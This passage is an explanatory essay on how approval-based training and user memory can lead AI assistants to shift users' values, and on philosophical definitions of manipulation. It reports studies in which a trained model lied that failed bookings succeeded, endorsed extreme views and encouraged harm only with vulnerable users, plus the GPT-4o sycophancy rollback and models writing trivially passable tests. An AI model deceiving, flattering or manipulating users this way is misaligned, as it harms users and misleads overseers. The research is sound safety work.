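The loop described so far assumes that an assistant adapts to its picture of the user. Models also have leanings of their own. *Model vs. User* (Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues, 2026) simulated conversations in which one AI model played a user arguing for a particular value over ten turns and another played the assistant. The conversations covered two tradeoffs: independence against security, and concern for others against personal power. The researchers steered the assistant towards the user's value, towards the opposite one, or not at all. They used a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to estimate which value the assistant was expressing.

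Without user pressure or steering, all three assistant models favoured independence over security, and concern for others over power. When only the user pushed for a value, the assistant tended to follow, and steering it in the same direction usually added little. When the user and the steering pulled in opposite directions, the assistant followed whichever matched the model's original leaning in 39 of 48 cases, and it made little difference whether that was the user or the steering.

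This suggests that a feedback loop will reinforce some values more easily than others. These models would do little to counter a user's leaning towards independence. If a user prefers a secure job near their parents, the assistant might drift back towards favouring independence, whatever is in its notes. Yun's team found a similar bias when a model inferred people's values from a month of chats.

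Early effects of steering often faded. In one set of conversations, the model Qwen3-14B began with a strong preference for independence, scoring 2.10 on the probe's scale, but its score fell to between 0.1 and 0.4 from the second turn onwards. A stored guess might similarly lose influence during a long conversation, which would slow the reinforcement. But user memory can reintroduce the guess at the start of every new chat.

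The users in these conversations were all simulated and had instructions to keep pushing for one value. They couldn't be persuaded of anything, so the study can't show how an assistant's leanings affect people. The assistant models were also small or old by the standards of late 2026.

### Loops that run through many users

A similar loop can operate across a population. Developers train models on what people write and prefer, people learn from the models, and developers then train new models on what those people write. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this process will lead people to converge on false beliefs that are hard to dislodge. The paper supports the idea with a mathematical model, a simulation and an analysis of real conversations.

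In the mathematical model, N − 1 people and one AI try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes their own noisy observations and also listens to the AI, which bases its estimate on what all the people believe. The people treat the AI as an independent source, so they count their own opinions again when they hear them back. If λ1 is how much the AI trusts each person and λ2 is how much each person trusts the AI, the group is certain to lock in to a false belief when:

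(N − 1)·λ1·λ2 > 1

Suppose there are 100 people and both trust levels are 0.2, so the people and the AI each give the other's opinions a fifth of their stated weight. The left side is then 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4. Opinions gain four times the weight each time they pass through the AI and back, while new observations arrive at a steady rate and soon count for almost nothing. If both trust levels are 0.05, the left side is 0.25, so the repeated opinions lose weight with each pass and the group finds the right answer.

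With one user and one assistant, N − 1 is 1, so lock-in requires at least one of them to trust the other's belief more than its own. The danger in this model therefore comes mainly from many people sharing an AI. A large population doesn't guarantee lock-in, because the AI may give each person less weight as the group grows. The model also assumes that one answer is correct for everyone. An hour of free time can be worth $15 to one person and $40 to another, and neither is mistaken, so the comparable harm for value tradeoffs would be a loss of variety in people's tradeoffs.

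In the simulation, 100 AI agents held opinions on four topics, including population decline, and repeatedly consulted an AI authority that summarized what the group believed. On every topic, the agents ended up close together near one end of the range of opinion. But the researchers had told the agents how much to trust the authority and instructed them to update their beliefs after hearing from it, so some convergence is unsurprising.

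The observational evidence comes from WildChat, a dataset covering a year of conversations between ChatGPT models and about 167,000 users. Qiu and colleagues measured how varied the concepts in users' messages were, focusing on those related to morality, politics or religion. Over the year, this variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users. In the main analysis, the trend turned downward after each of three model updates. Among the most active users, all six versions of a further test pointed to a decline after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

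The data come from real people, but they don't show that a feedback loop caused the decline. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know why variety fell and couldn't rule out every other cause. The analysis counts the concepts people mention, and someone can write about fewer moral topics without changing their mind on any of them.

Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot came closer to observing a loop in people when they found in laboratory experiments that interacting with AI can amplify human biases. Qiu and colleagues, who cite this work, caution that this kind of evidence comes from artificial tasks, such as sorting images into two categories, which are very different from deciding what an evening at home is worth.

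Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, model what happens when preferences themselves move. In each round, a model produces several outputs, users pick the ones they like, and developers train the next model on those picks. Users' preferences then shift part of the way towards the new model's typical output:

new preference = (1 − β) × old preference + β × average output

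Here β is how quickly preferences adapt. In a simplified case with two kinds of career advice, advice that favours free time scores +1 and advice that favours money scores −1. Users' preference w lies between those values, and each round of picking multiplies the odds of time-friendly advice by e^(2w). Suppose the model starts by giving both kinds equally often, users lean slightly towards time (w = 0.1), and β is 0.2.

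| Round | Time-friendly advice, trained only on users' picks | Users' preference | Time-friendly advice, with 70% balanced outside data | Users' preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.10 | 50% | 0.10 |
| 5 | 80% | 0.29 | 51% | 0.05 |
| 10 | 99.8% | 0.73 | 51% | 0.03 |

When the model is trained only on users' picks, it ends up giving almost entirely time-friendly advice, and users come to want it. Wei and colleagues call this "winner lock-in". They prove that it happens whenever one kind of output starts far enough ahead in both the model's output and users' preferences, and that mixing in enough data from outside the loop leads to a single stable outcome, whatever the starting point. In the example, balanced outside data keeps the advice balanced but also erodes users' original preference for time. Someone has to choose the outside data, and that choice also influences what users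 come to want.

If users' preferences were fixed, repeated picking would narrow the model's output towards what they had wanted from the start. If exposure to the advice changes their preferences, the output can narrow towards something else. Suppose 90% of the advice initially favours time, while users lean slightly towards money (w = −0.05). After one round, exposure has moved their preference to +0.12, in favour of time, and advice favouring time eventually dominates. Anyone who looked only at the later rounds would conclude that the model was giving users what they wanted.

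Wei and colleagues checked their results by training image and text generators, without human participants. The work still assumes both that real preferences move steadily towards a model's output and how quickly they do so. Some people move in the opposite direction, for example by applying for a promotion after many suggestions that they slow down.

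## Why training on user approval can reward changing the user

A loop between an assistant's guesses and a user's reactions can shift what the user wants even if nothing in the assistant's training favours the shift. Training on user approval can add an incentive to cause it. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to write answers that get a high score, called the reward. If the reward comes from users' ratings, a model can get more of it by giving users what they want, or by changing what they want into something easier to provide. Training can reinforce either behaviour, even if nobody intends the model to change what users want.

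### A five-round example

Suppose an assistant advises a user about work and free time once a month for five months, and the user rates each month's advice out of 10. The user cares about both money and time, so good advice is hard to give. Advice that fits their present preferences earns a 6.

The assistant could instead spend the first month praising free time. The user finds this preachy and rates the month a 4. But afterwards they want free time above almost everything else. The assistant can easily satisfy that preference by suggesting that they turn down work, and they rate each later month a 9. By their original preferences, that advice would deserve a 3.

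| Policy and scoring | Month 1 | Months 2 to 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve present preferences | 6 | 6 each | 30 |
| Shift preferences, scored by those the user has at the time | 4 | 9 each | 40 |
| Shift preferences, scored by the original ones | 4 | 3 each | 16 |

When a developer adds up the ratings, the shift scores 40 and the alternative scores 30, so training favours the shift. By the user's original preferences, the shift scores only 16 and the alternative still scores 30. Both sums are correct, and more ratings wouldn't show which one to use.

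### A model in which preferences can change

The standard mathematical model of this kind of training is the Markov decision process. It has states (the situations that can arise), actions, transitions (the chance that an action in one state leads to another state) and a reward function that scores each step and never changes.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process adds θ, the person's "cognitive state", which covers anything that affects how they evaluate a step, including beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. The transitions and rewards become:

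T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) = the chance that action a, taken in state s with a person in θ, leads to state s′ and a person in θ′

R_θ(s, a, s′) = the score that a person in θ gives to that step

In the example, θ is either "original" or "shifted". Talking up free time changes the user's θ from "original" to "shifted". The numbers 6, 4, 9 and 3 are values of R.

The best policy in an ordinary decision process is the one with the highest expected total reward. Here each step has a different score for each θ, so there may be no policy that is best under every θ. Carroll and colleagues call such a problem normatively ambiguous. They give the example of Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob currently never wants to see conspiracy theories, even if he comes to believe them, but as a believer he would always want to see them, even if he later stopped believing.

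Most people would side with the original Bob, but the mathematics gives his original preferences no priority. The same numbers could describe an exhausted user whose assistant helped them notice that they were missing their children's early years, and many people would side with that user's later preferences. The section on manipulation discusses which changes wrong the user.

In the model, a policy influences someone if their θ develops differently than it would have if the system had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is best under that objective influences the person.

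### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives a developer could choose. The table applies them to the five months of advice, assuming the user's preferences would have stayed the same without the assistant.

| Objective | How it scores the advice | Result in the example | What it permits or blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the preferences the user has each month | Shift, 40 to 30 | Permits any shift that later ratings pay for |
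| Final reward | By the preferences the user ends with | Shift | Permits shifts however much the user would have objected beforehand |
| Initial reward | By the preferences the user starts with | Serve, 30 to 16 | Blocks changes of mind, including good ones |
| Natural-shifts reward | By the preferences the user would have had without the assistant | Serve | Blocks improvements that need the assistant's help |
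| Constrained real-time reward | By current preferences, with a ban on altering their course | Serve | Blocks all influence, even if welcome |
| Myopic reward | By this month's rating only | Serve, 6 to 4 | Permits shifts that please at once |
| Privileged reward | By preferences that somebody has declared correct | Depends on the declaration | Permits influence the user may reject, and blocks changes that conflict with the declared preferences |
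| ParetoUD | By every set of preferences the user could reach, compared with having no assistant | Serve or do nothing | Blocks anything that one of those sets counts as worse than no assistant |

Real-time reward is appealing because the person living through each month scores it. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximize clicks work roughly this way. Final reward scores every month in hindsight, by the preferences the user ends up with. Carroll and colleagues compare it to the usual way of training language models on human ratings, since people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. In the example, the last four months alone earn 36 points by the final preferences, more than the 30 from serving the user's original preferences.

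Scoring by the user's initial preferences, to remove the incentive to change them, can keep the user from moving on from those preferences. If the developer had measured the user's preferences just after the shift, the assistant would treat those as the standard and steer the user back whenever they began to reconsider. Scoring this way can also push people away from where they started. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. The best policy by that ambition is to turn him into a poet, and the system keeps encouraging him to continue even after he comes to hate the life.

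The natural-shifts objective avoids some of this lock-in. If the user would have come to value free time anyway after having a child, the scores change to reflect that. But if the user would never have worked out what a pension scheme is worth without an explanation, the scores don't reflect what they learn from it. The constrained version also rules out the explanation if it would change how the user evaluates the offers.

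The researchers' own proposal is Pareto-unambiguous desirability (ParetoUD). A policy qualifies only if it does at least as well as having no assistant by every set of preferences the user could come to have. Suppose having no assistant would score 5 a month by the original preferences, or 25 in total. Shifting the user's preferences scores 16, so it fails. Serving the user scores 30, which is enough by the original preferences, but it must also pass by the shifted ones, because the user could come to have them. If someone devoted to free time would find balanced advice worse than none, the assistant has to stay silent.

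Kanwal and Tran object that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing. They would allow influence within limits, one of which is that the person endorses the outcome in retrospect. However, their formula for this limit uses only the preferences the person ends up with. The user in the example ends up delighted, so the shift would satisfy that limit. Kanwal and Tran call the limit "reflective endorsement", but unlike the stricter sense of the term, it doesn't require the person to learn how the new preference arose. They also propose other limits, including one on manipulation.

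Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no objective that handles every case, even if the developer knows exactly what people want and how each action would change it. Real developers don't know this, so their problem is harder.

### Training on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what models learn from user ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already gone through safety training, and used language models to simulate the users. The conversations covered emotional support, travel booking, advice about risky decisions, and politics. After each batch of conversations, the researchers trained the model towards the highest-rated answers and away from the lowest-rated ones, then repeated the process with the updated model.

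Harmful behaviour appeared within a few repetitions. When a booking failed, the model learned to tell users it had succeeded, since they couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it. In the political conversations, it began to agree with extreme views.

For the emotional-support conversations, the researchers also tried a more realistic mix in which only some users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users did, the model learned to recognize them from background information and encouraged harmful choices with them while behaving properly with everyone else. Someone checking 100 random conversations would expect about two with these vulnerable users, and could easily see none. In a real assistant, user memory could supply similar background information.

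The safeguards had limited success. Mixing in examples of safe behaviour improved the model's results on standard safety tests but did little to reduce the harm, even when the examples made up as much as three-quarters of the training data. Having another AI remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model began to talk users out of travelling instead. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little difference between the harmful models and the original.

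Most of this evidence is about winning ratings rather than changing preferences, because the simulated users had no lasting preferences to change. The closest case is the advice conversations, where the model learned to play down the drawbacks of a risky step the user was considering. More users then took the step, enjoyed it at first, and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. As in the five-month example, the model influenced the user first and was rewarded later. But the researchers had written the enjoyment into the simulation, and they call that set-up unrealistic.

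### The GPT-4o rollback

A few months later, a milder version of the problem reached real users when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI also reported that user memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

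Before the release, some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, the small group of users who tried the update liked it, and no test measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would block future releases over problems of this kind even when user trials look good.

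This episode is the clearest public case of approval-based training contributing to a harmful change in a widely used assistant. OpenAI changed several things at once, so the effect of the ratings can't be isolated. OpenAI also reported how the model behaved, but not whether users' values changed in the few days it was available.

### When approval favours agreement

Newer research supports part of the 2024 argument and narrows another part. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the full paper on Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations, also covers conversations that users had rated. Those with a moderate or severe potential to disempower users, by distorting their beliefs, value judgments or actions, received thumbs-up ratings more often than average. One example is a user asking Claude to make a moral judgment for them. A model that Anthropic had trained to score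 answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness also sometimes gave a higher score to the more disempowering answer.

These ratings come from real people, which the simulations lacked. But the researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, and they note that some users may want to defer to an assistant. People who rate their conversations may also differ from those who don't.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved that training on a learned reward increases agreement with a user's false belief only when agreeing answers tend to earn more than correcting ones. In their model, training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(β × reward) and rescales, where β sets how strongly training favors high-reward answers. Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken user 20% of the time, every agreeing answer earns 1, and every correction earns 0.

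| Strength of training (β) | Agreement if agreeing earns 1 more | Agreement if correcting earns 1 more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 40% | 8% |
| 3 | 83% | 1% |

The same training can therefore make sycophancy much worse or nearly remove it. To see which is more common, Shapira and colleagues had a language model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many factual questions in which the user suggested something false or challenged the answer. They scored the answers with publicly available reward models, and the agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When they picked the highest-scoring of several answers, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the others.

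They also conjecture that the bias is stronger when people rate answers to their own questions, because someone with a misconception will prefer answers that agree with it. Thumbs-up ratings come from the person who asked, while paid raters often judge answers to other people's questions.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a weak preference for agreement in human comparisons, and it varied with the stakes. From low-stakes to high-stakes claims, the gap in favour of agreement grew from 7.8 to 16.3 percentage points among Chatbot Arena's users but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 among the crowdworkers in HH-RLHF. They also point out that data in which users are mostly right can reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model that agreement itself is rewarded.

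Not all sycophancy comes from training on approval, either. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of small open models at different stages of training. Every model that had only learned to predict text already leaned towards an answer that someone had suggested in the question. These models mostly didn't drop a correct answer when the user objected, but that habit appeared in every version with further training. Two of those versions had learned from example answers but hadn't yet trained on preferences, so the habit doesn't require a reward for approval. All the tests used multiple-choice questions with a right answer, which a value tradeoff doesn't have.

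### Would a shorter horizon help?

One reply to this argument is that a system gains from changing the user only if its training counts later rewards. Over n months, serving the user earns a total reward of 6n, while changing the user earns 9n − 5. Changing the user therefore earns less after one month (4 versus 6) but more after two (13 versus 12). An assistant trained on one month at a time would have no incentive to change the user.

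The reply is correct about this kind of influence, and Carroll and colleagues prove a result that supports it. If a lasting shift raises the average reward above the highest average the system could get without it, causing the shift will yield more total reward over a long enough horizon, however low the reward is at first. If the first month of persuasion scored −100 instead of 4, persuasion would still yield more total reward after 37 months. A shorter horizon also rules out any influence that takes longer than that to carry out.

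In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues tested a short-horizon training method at Google DeepMind. The method rewards each action based on its immediate reward and an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later, but not on what actually happens later. In one task, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught the model to write tests that were trivial to pass. Training with MONA led to lower measured scores but better programs.

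Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't fix a single answer that gets too high a reward, such as a sycophantic one. If the first month of promoting free time were flattering instead of preachy and scored a 7, it would immediately beat the 6 for honest service. The harmful behaviour that Williams's team found also arose in conversations of one or two turns. When they tried up to ten turns, training became unstable and the harm didn't increase much, although they expect better training methods to change that. MONA's overseer would also have to decide whether a change in the user's preferences was an improvement, a question on which the eight objectives differed.

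A short horizon can even hide harm that a longer one would expose. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a click today but later loses the user's trust, so only a system that counts later clicks has a reason to avoid it. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the rollback, OpenAI blames too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That should discourage flattery that people soon tire of, but it could also reward a lasting change in what satisfies them.

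Developers can lengthen the period over which approval counts without changing the training method. Suppose a company compares two versions of an assistant for three months and keeps the one with the higher ratings. If the version that shifts its users scores 22 and the other scores 18, the company keeps the one that shifts its users, even if both versions learned only from ratings of single answers.

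### Would more objectives help?

Real assistants learn from several rewards at once, which could also weaken the incentive. Suppose the developer adds reviewers who score the five months by the user's original preferences. If the ratings have weight w and the reviewers' scores have weight 1 − w, the shift earns 40w + 16(1 − w), while serving the user earns 30 on both measures. The shift earns less than serving the user when w is below about 0.58. With equal weights, it earns 28 compared with 30.

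The protection depends on what the second objective measures. If the reviewers check only facts, and the advice is equally accurate either way, their ratings add the same amount to both policies' scores and the shift still wins. The protection also depends on the balance between the two objectives, since raising w from 0.5 to 0.6 lifts the shift's score to 30.4, just enough to win. OpenAI described something similar when it said that new signals had weakened the one that had been holding sycophancy back.

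Meta tried such a mixture with real users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's replies would receive a heart emoji, as about 0.1% did. They then used its predictions as a reward alongside those for helpfulness and safety, and compared three versions of the chatbot on at least a million prompts each.

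| Weights for helpfulness, safety and hearts | Change in rate of heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.3, 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.7, 0.3, 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.7, 0.3, 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye. With the highest weight on hearts, it sometimes said goodbye in reply after reply. The researchers didn't see this repetition with the lower weight, which supports the idea that other objectives can limit a bad incentive. Still, the share of replies with "bye" nearly tripled, both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original, and safety scores fell.

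It is easy to notice when a chatbot says goodbye too often. Han and colleagues suggest training on retention and trust in future, which would make problems harder to spot. People may return because the assistant serves them well or because they have come to want what it offers. None of the three rewards measured whether users' preferences had changed, so none could directly penalize a change. To penalize it directly, a developer would need to estimate what the same people would have wanted without the assistant.

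## When influence on a user's values is manipulation

A developer who could measure every change an assistant caused in its users' preferences would still have to decide which changes were wrong. An assistant can change what someone wants by explaining a pension scheme or by making them feel guilty about their children, and most people would object only to the guilt. Manipulation is the usual name for the objectionable kind of influence. Philosophers disagree about how to define it, and whether some things an assistant could easily do count as manipulation depends on the definition.

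The user is choosing between offer A, which pays more, and offer B, which has a shorter week. Here are four ways the assistant could influence how much they value free time.

| Case | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| Accidental anchor | Asks, "Would a free hour be worth $50 to you, or less?" It picks $50 only to make the question concrete, but the figure pulls the user's answer upward |
| Guilt | Knows from user memory that the user missed their daughter's school play. Asks them to picture her searching the audience, then asks what a free hour is worth |
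| One-sided summary | Lists five true things the user has said about missing their family and leaves out three about money worries |
| Open argument | Tells the user they may be undervaluing free time, gives reasons and invites objections. The user changes their mind |

### Four definitions

The common idea that manipulation bypasses reason seems to cover either too little or too much. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) points out that if "bypass" means leaving reasoning out completely, ordinary guilt trips, nagging and flattery don't count, because the person still thinks about what to do. Subliminal advertising would count if it worked as people imagine. A looser version counts any influence that works by something other than reasons. That covers the anchor and the school play, but also dressing up for a job interview and showing drivers graphic pictures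 of crashes, which few people would call manipulation.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which a person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The one-sided summary fits this definition well, since the user can't see which remarks the assistant left out. The anchor is hidden too, but they count only influence that someone means to hide. Guilt trips are the hard case because they are usually obvious. Defenders of the definition can reply that someone who recognizes a guilt trip can weigh it like any other reason, and if they give in, they have acted on a bad reason without being manipulated. This reply is less convincing when the assistant has a long memory. The user may notice the guilt without realizing that the assistant picked the school play from hundreds of stored facts because it would hurt.

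Noggle (1996) argues in *Manipulative Actions* that a manipulator tries to lead someone astray by giving them beliefs, desires or emotions that the manipulator considers less than ideal for them. Ideally, beliefs are true, emotions suit the situation, and attention goes to what matters most for the choice. The one-sided summary is therefore manipulative if the assistant treats the missing remarks as important, even though the summary contains nothing false. Mentioning the school play is manipulative if the assistant treats the resulting guilt as out of proportion, but some guilt may be appropriate if the user keeps breaking promises to their daughter.

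Under this definition, someone who sincerely believes that every working parent should feel terrible isn't manipulating the parents they upset. Other philosophers therefore ask whether the emotion is actually inappropriate, whatever the influencer thinks. That version is easier to apply to a language model, which may not have a view about how guilty anyone should feel.

*Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2015) treats manipulation as a matter of degree. An influence is manipulative to the extent that it doesn't "sufficiently engage or appeal to" a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. Sunstein's test cases include a father who asks an adult child to visit by mentioning the years he spent raising them and how little time he may have left, and a warning that a health risk will triple when it will only rise from 1 to 3 in 100,000. He considers the warning mildly manipulative,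 though perhaps justified if it saves lives. He doesn't consider all framing manipulative, since telling people what they lose by wasting energy, instead of what they would gain by saving it, probably leaves them able to judge for themselves.

By this standard, the anchor isn't manipulation, while the school play and the one-sided summary probably are. Sunstein accepts that even a true disclosure can be manipulative if it fixes attention on one aspect of a situation. He deliberately leaves a lot to judgment with the word "sufficiently". Barnhill (2016) questions whether a lack of reflection is the right test. Sunstein concedes that some reactions, such as an immediate liking for a food, are properly automatic, and that someone might manipulate those too. For example, an assistant that mentioned loneliness whenever a user brought up a quiet evening at home could spoil the user's enjoyment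 of such evenings without interfering with deliberation.

| Definition | Accidental anchor | Guilt | One-sided summary | Open argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any non-rational influence | Yes | Yes | Not clearly | No |
| Hidden influence | No, because nobody meant to hide it | Only if the user can't tell why the example came up | Yes, if the assistant means to hide the omission | No |
| Noggle | No | Yes, if the assistant treats the guilt as excessive | Yes, if the assistant treats the omitted remarks as important | No |
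| Sunstein | No | Probably | Probably | No |

Open argument isn't manipulation under any of the definitions, although it may change the user's values more than anything else in the table. An assistant can still wrong a user by arguing, for example by making a new case for shorter hours every week after the user has asked it to drop the subject, even if every argument is sound.

### Does manipulation require intent?

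Sunstein insists that manipulation needs an intentional manipulator. Cold weather can change people's decisions without engaging their capacity to reflect, but it doesn't manipulate them. This requirement is hard to apply to assistants that learn from approval. Such an assistant might come to use examples like the school play because conversations containing them got good ratings, without anyone at the company choosing or even noticing the examples.

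Conscious intent seems too strict a requirement for manipulation, even between people. The philosopher Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, and Joan seems to be manipulating them, though she doesn't consciously mean to. Marcia Baron argues that it is enough to want someone to do something and be reckless about how one gets them to do it.

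The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several possible answers to whether software can manipulate people. One is to drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional, and another is to keep it and deny that software manipulates. Some philosophers say that software manipulates only in a looser sense. Michael Klenk instead defines manipulation as influence by someone who disregards whether their method shows the other person real reasons. A related proposal is to blame designers who didn't take enough care to prevent manipulative behaviour.

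Klenk's definition suits assistants best, because a developer can apply it without knowing whether a language model has intentions. For example, the developer could check whether the assistant brings up the school play even when the user is choosing between two jobs with the same hours. If it does, the example isn't there to inform the choice. The drawback is that a lot of harmless behaviour also fits the definition, such as that of a shopkeeper who plays cheerful music and rarely considers whether it gives customers a reason to buy.

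### Does every question manipulate?

The experiments on constructed preferences suggest a more sweeping worry, which can be written as an argument:

1. A user with no settled tradeoff constructs one while answering a question about it.
2. The tradeoff they construct depends partly on how the assistant asks.
3. So no way of asking such a user is neutral.
4. So every way of asking such a user manipulates them.

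The first two steps have experimental support, although the size of the effect varies widely and some irrelevant numbers barely matter. The argument doesn't apply to users with settled views, such as someone who keeps the Sabbath. Even for other users, step 4 follows from step 3 only if any influence on preferences that isn't neutral is manipulation. That premise is false when stated so broadly, because explaining a pension scheme and arguing openly can both influence preferences in ways that aren't neutral, without being manipulation.

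A defender can make the premise much harder to dismiss by narrowing it to influence that gives the person no reason, that the person can't notice, and that the influencer knows about. Unlike a friend who asks a leading question without realising it, an assistant that has learned about anchoring knows that mentioning $50 will push an undecided user towards offer B and that mentioning $10 will push them towards offer A. If it mentions either figure, it knowingly pushes the user in a way they can't notice, without giving a reason. An open question pushes less, but it still leads people to think of some considerations before others.

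An assistant can't defend a deliberately slanted question by saying that every question has some slant. That defence treats knowing about a side effect as equivalent to choosing a question for the sake of that effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example of a crowded subway car shows the difference. Passengers can't avoid bumping into one another, but that doesn't excuse Jones, who uses the crush to shove a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. The other passengers aren't shoving anyone, even if they know they will bump into people, which suggests that an assistant isn't manipulating a user merely by knowing that its question has some slant.

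The assistant can also tell the user about the effect. It could say, "People's answers tend to drift towards the first number they hear. Would you have said the same if I'd started at $10?" A warning alone may not be enough, and Sunstein argues that transparency doesn't justify manipulation, but the follow-up question gives the user a way to correct the answer. The argument therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that an assistant influences the user carelessly, and so manipulates them by Klenk's definition, if it knows its question tilts the answer and could easily correct for this but doesn't.

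### The doctor who helps form a preference

Doctors faced a version of this problem long before AI assistants did. Under the older model of medical consent, patients left decisions to their doctor. In shared decision-making, the newer model, the doctor gives expert advice and the patient has primary responsibility for the decision. This respects the patient's autonomy and protects the doctor from being accused of imposing an unwanted treatment.

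According to Slovic, the philosopher Douglas MacLean argued that this justification fails if patients form their preferences during the consultation. The doctor then can't say "it was the patient's decision" as though the patient had arrived with a preference and only needed facts. MacLean thought helping patients without dominating them takes a more involved conversation than doctors normally have.

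One reasonable definition of domination is control over the outcome that the patient has no practical way to challenge. A doctor who favours surgery can say so, explain why, describe the best case against it and suggest a second opinion. If the doctor instead mentions only the survival rate, knowing that patients agree more readily when they hear it than when they hear the death rate, the doctor has made the decision while appearing to leave it to the patient.

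An assistant that ends every answer with "but it's your decision" is in the same position as the doctor. If it has chosen which examples to give, what order to put them in, and which remembered details about the user to mention, those words don't return control to the user. In one respect the assistant has more power than the doctor, because it may remember what the user said about their marriage last winter. A patient can also usually tell when a doctor wants them to have an operation, whereas a user may assume that an assistant doesn't favor any option.

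### Reflective endorsement as a test

Another approach is to ask whether the user approves of a preference once they know how it arose and have thought it over, which is called reflective endorsement. If a user now values an hour at $40 because an assistant explained how little of the extra salary they would keep after tax, they would probably be glad to hear the explanation again. A user who learns that the assistant searched their history for painful memories might feel used. Sunstein similarly writes that a justified sense of betrayal afterwards is often the mark of manipulation.

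A person whose values have changed may endorse the change because of their new values. If the school play has made family time matter more to the user than anything else, they may be grateful for whatever changed their mind. Kanwal and Tran's formula has this weakness, but judging by the person's original preferences instead would block good changes of mind along with bad ones.

A better test separates the method from the result. The assistant could ask, "Would you have accepted it if I'd used your fear of debt in the same way to steer you towards offer A?" The user's new devotion to family time gives them no reason to approve of a method that would have led them away from it. If they would object, they are grateful only for the result, and the method remains suspect. If the assistant had instead explained tax fairly, the user would have no such objection.

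This test can fail too, because an assistant may change what users think of its methods as well as what they want. In the experiments by Cheng's team, people put more trust in the model that agreed with them, and many called it objective. People can also reject a good influence because they are embarrassed to have needed it. Endorsement after full disclosure is useful evidence, but not proof, that an influence was acceptable, and endorsement without disclosure is very weak evidence.

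### Preferences shaped by circumstances

Some preferences would pass the test even though nobody would choose the way they arose. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discusses adaptive preferences, which people form by unconsciously adjusting what they want to what they can get. For example, a user who has never had a job with reasonable hours may conclude that free time is overrated.

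Elster distinguishes sour grapes, where people stop wanting what they can't have, from deliberately training oneself to want less and from learning. Someone who has tried both long and short hours and prefers long ones has learned something, and should still prefer them if offered shorter hours again. The fox who dismisses the grapes he can't reach would probably change his mind if someone lowered the branch. An assistant can't easily tell which kind of user it is talking to. If it accepts what the user says, it may help keep them in a situation they would gladly leave, but if it tells them they don't really mean it, it is deciding for them what they want. Describing options they may not know about, such as a right to request flexible hours, avoids both mistakes because it lets them reconsider without telling them what to want.

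L. A. Paul raises a different problem in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences, such as becoming a parent, teach people things they couldn't have known beforehand and also change what they care about. If an assistant asks a childless user how much a free hour will be worth to them once they have a baby, the user may have no real answer. The assistant also can't simply ask what the user's later self would endorse, because that self will exist only if they have the child. Paul suggests that people facing such choices ask whether they want to discover who they would become. The assistant can report what other parents say, but it shouldn't claim to know how this user will feel.

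Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposes giving a person's past, present and future selves each some weight and choosing the option with the best weighted average. Suppose the user now values an hour at $40, so offer A scores 39 and offer B scores 61. Taking A would gradually turn them into someone who values an hour at $15 and scores A at 63. Taking B would leave them as they are. If the present self has weight w and the later self has the rest:

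value of A = 39w + 63(1 − w)

value of B = 61

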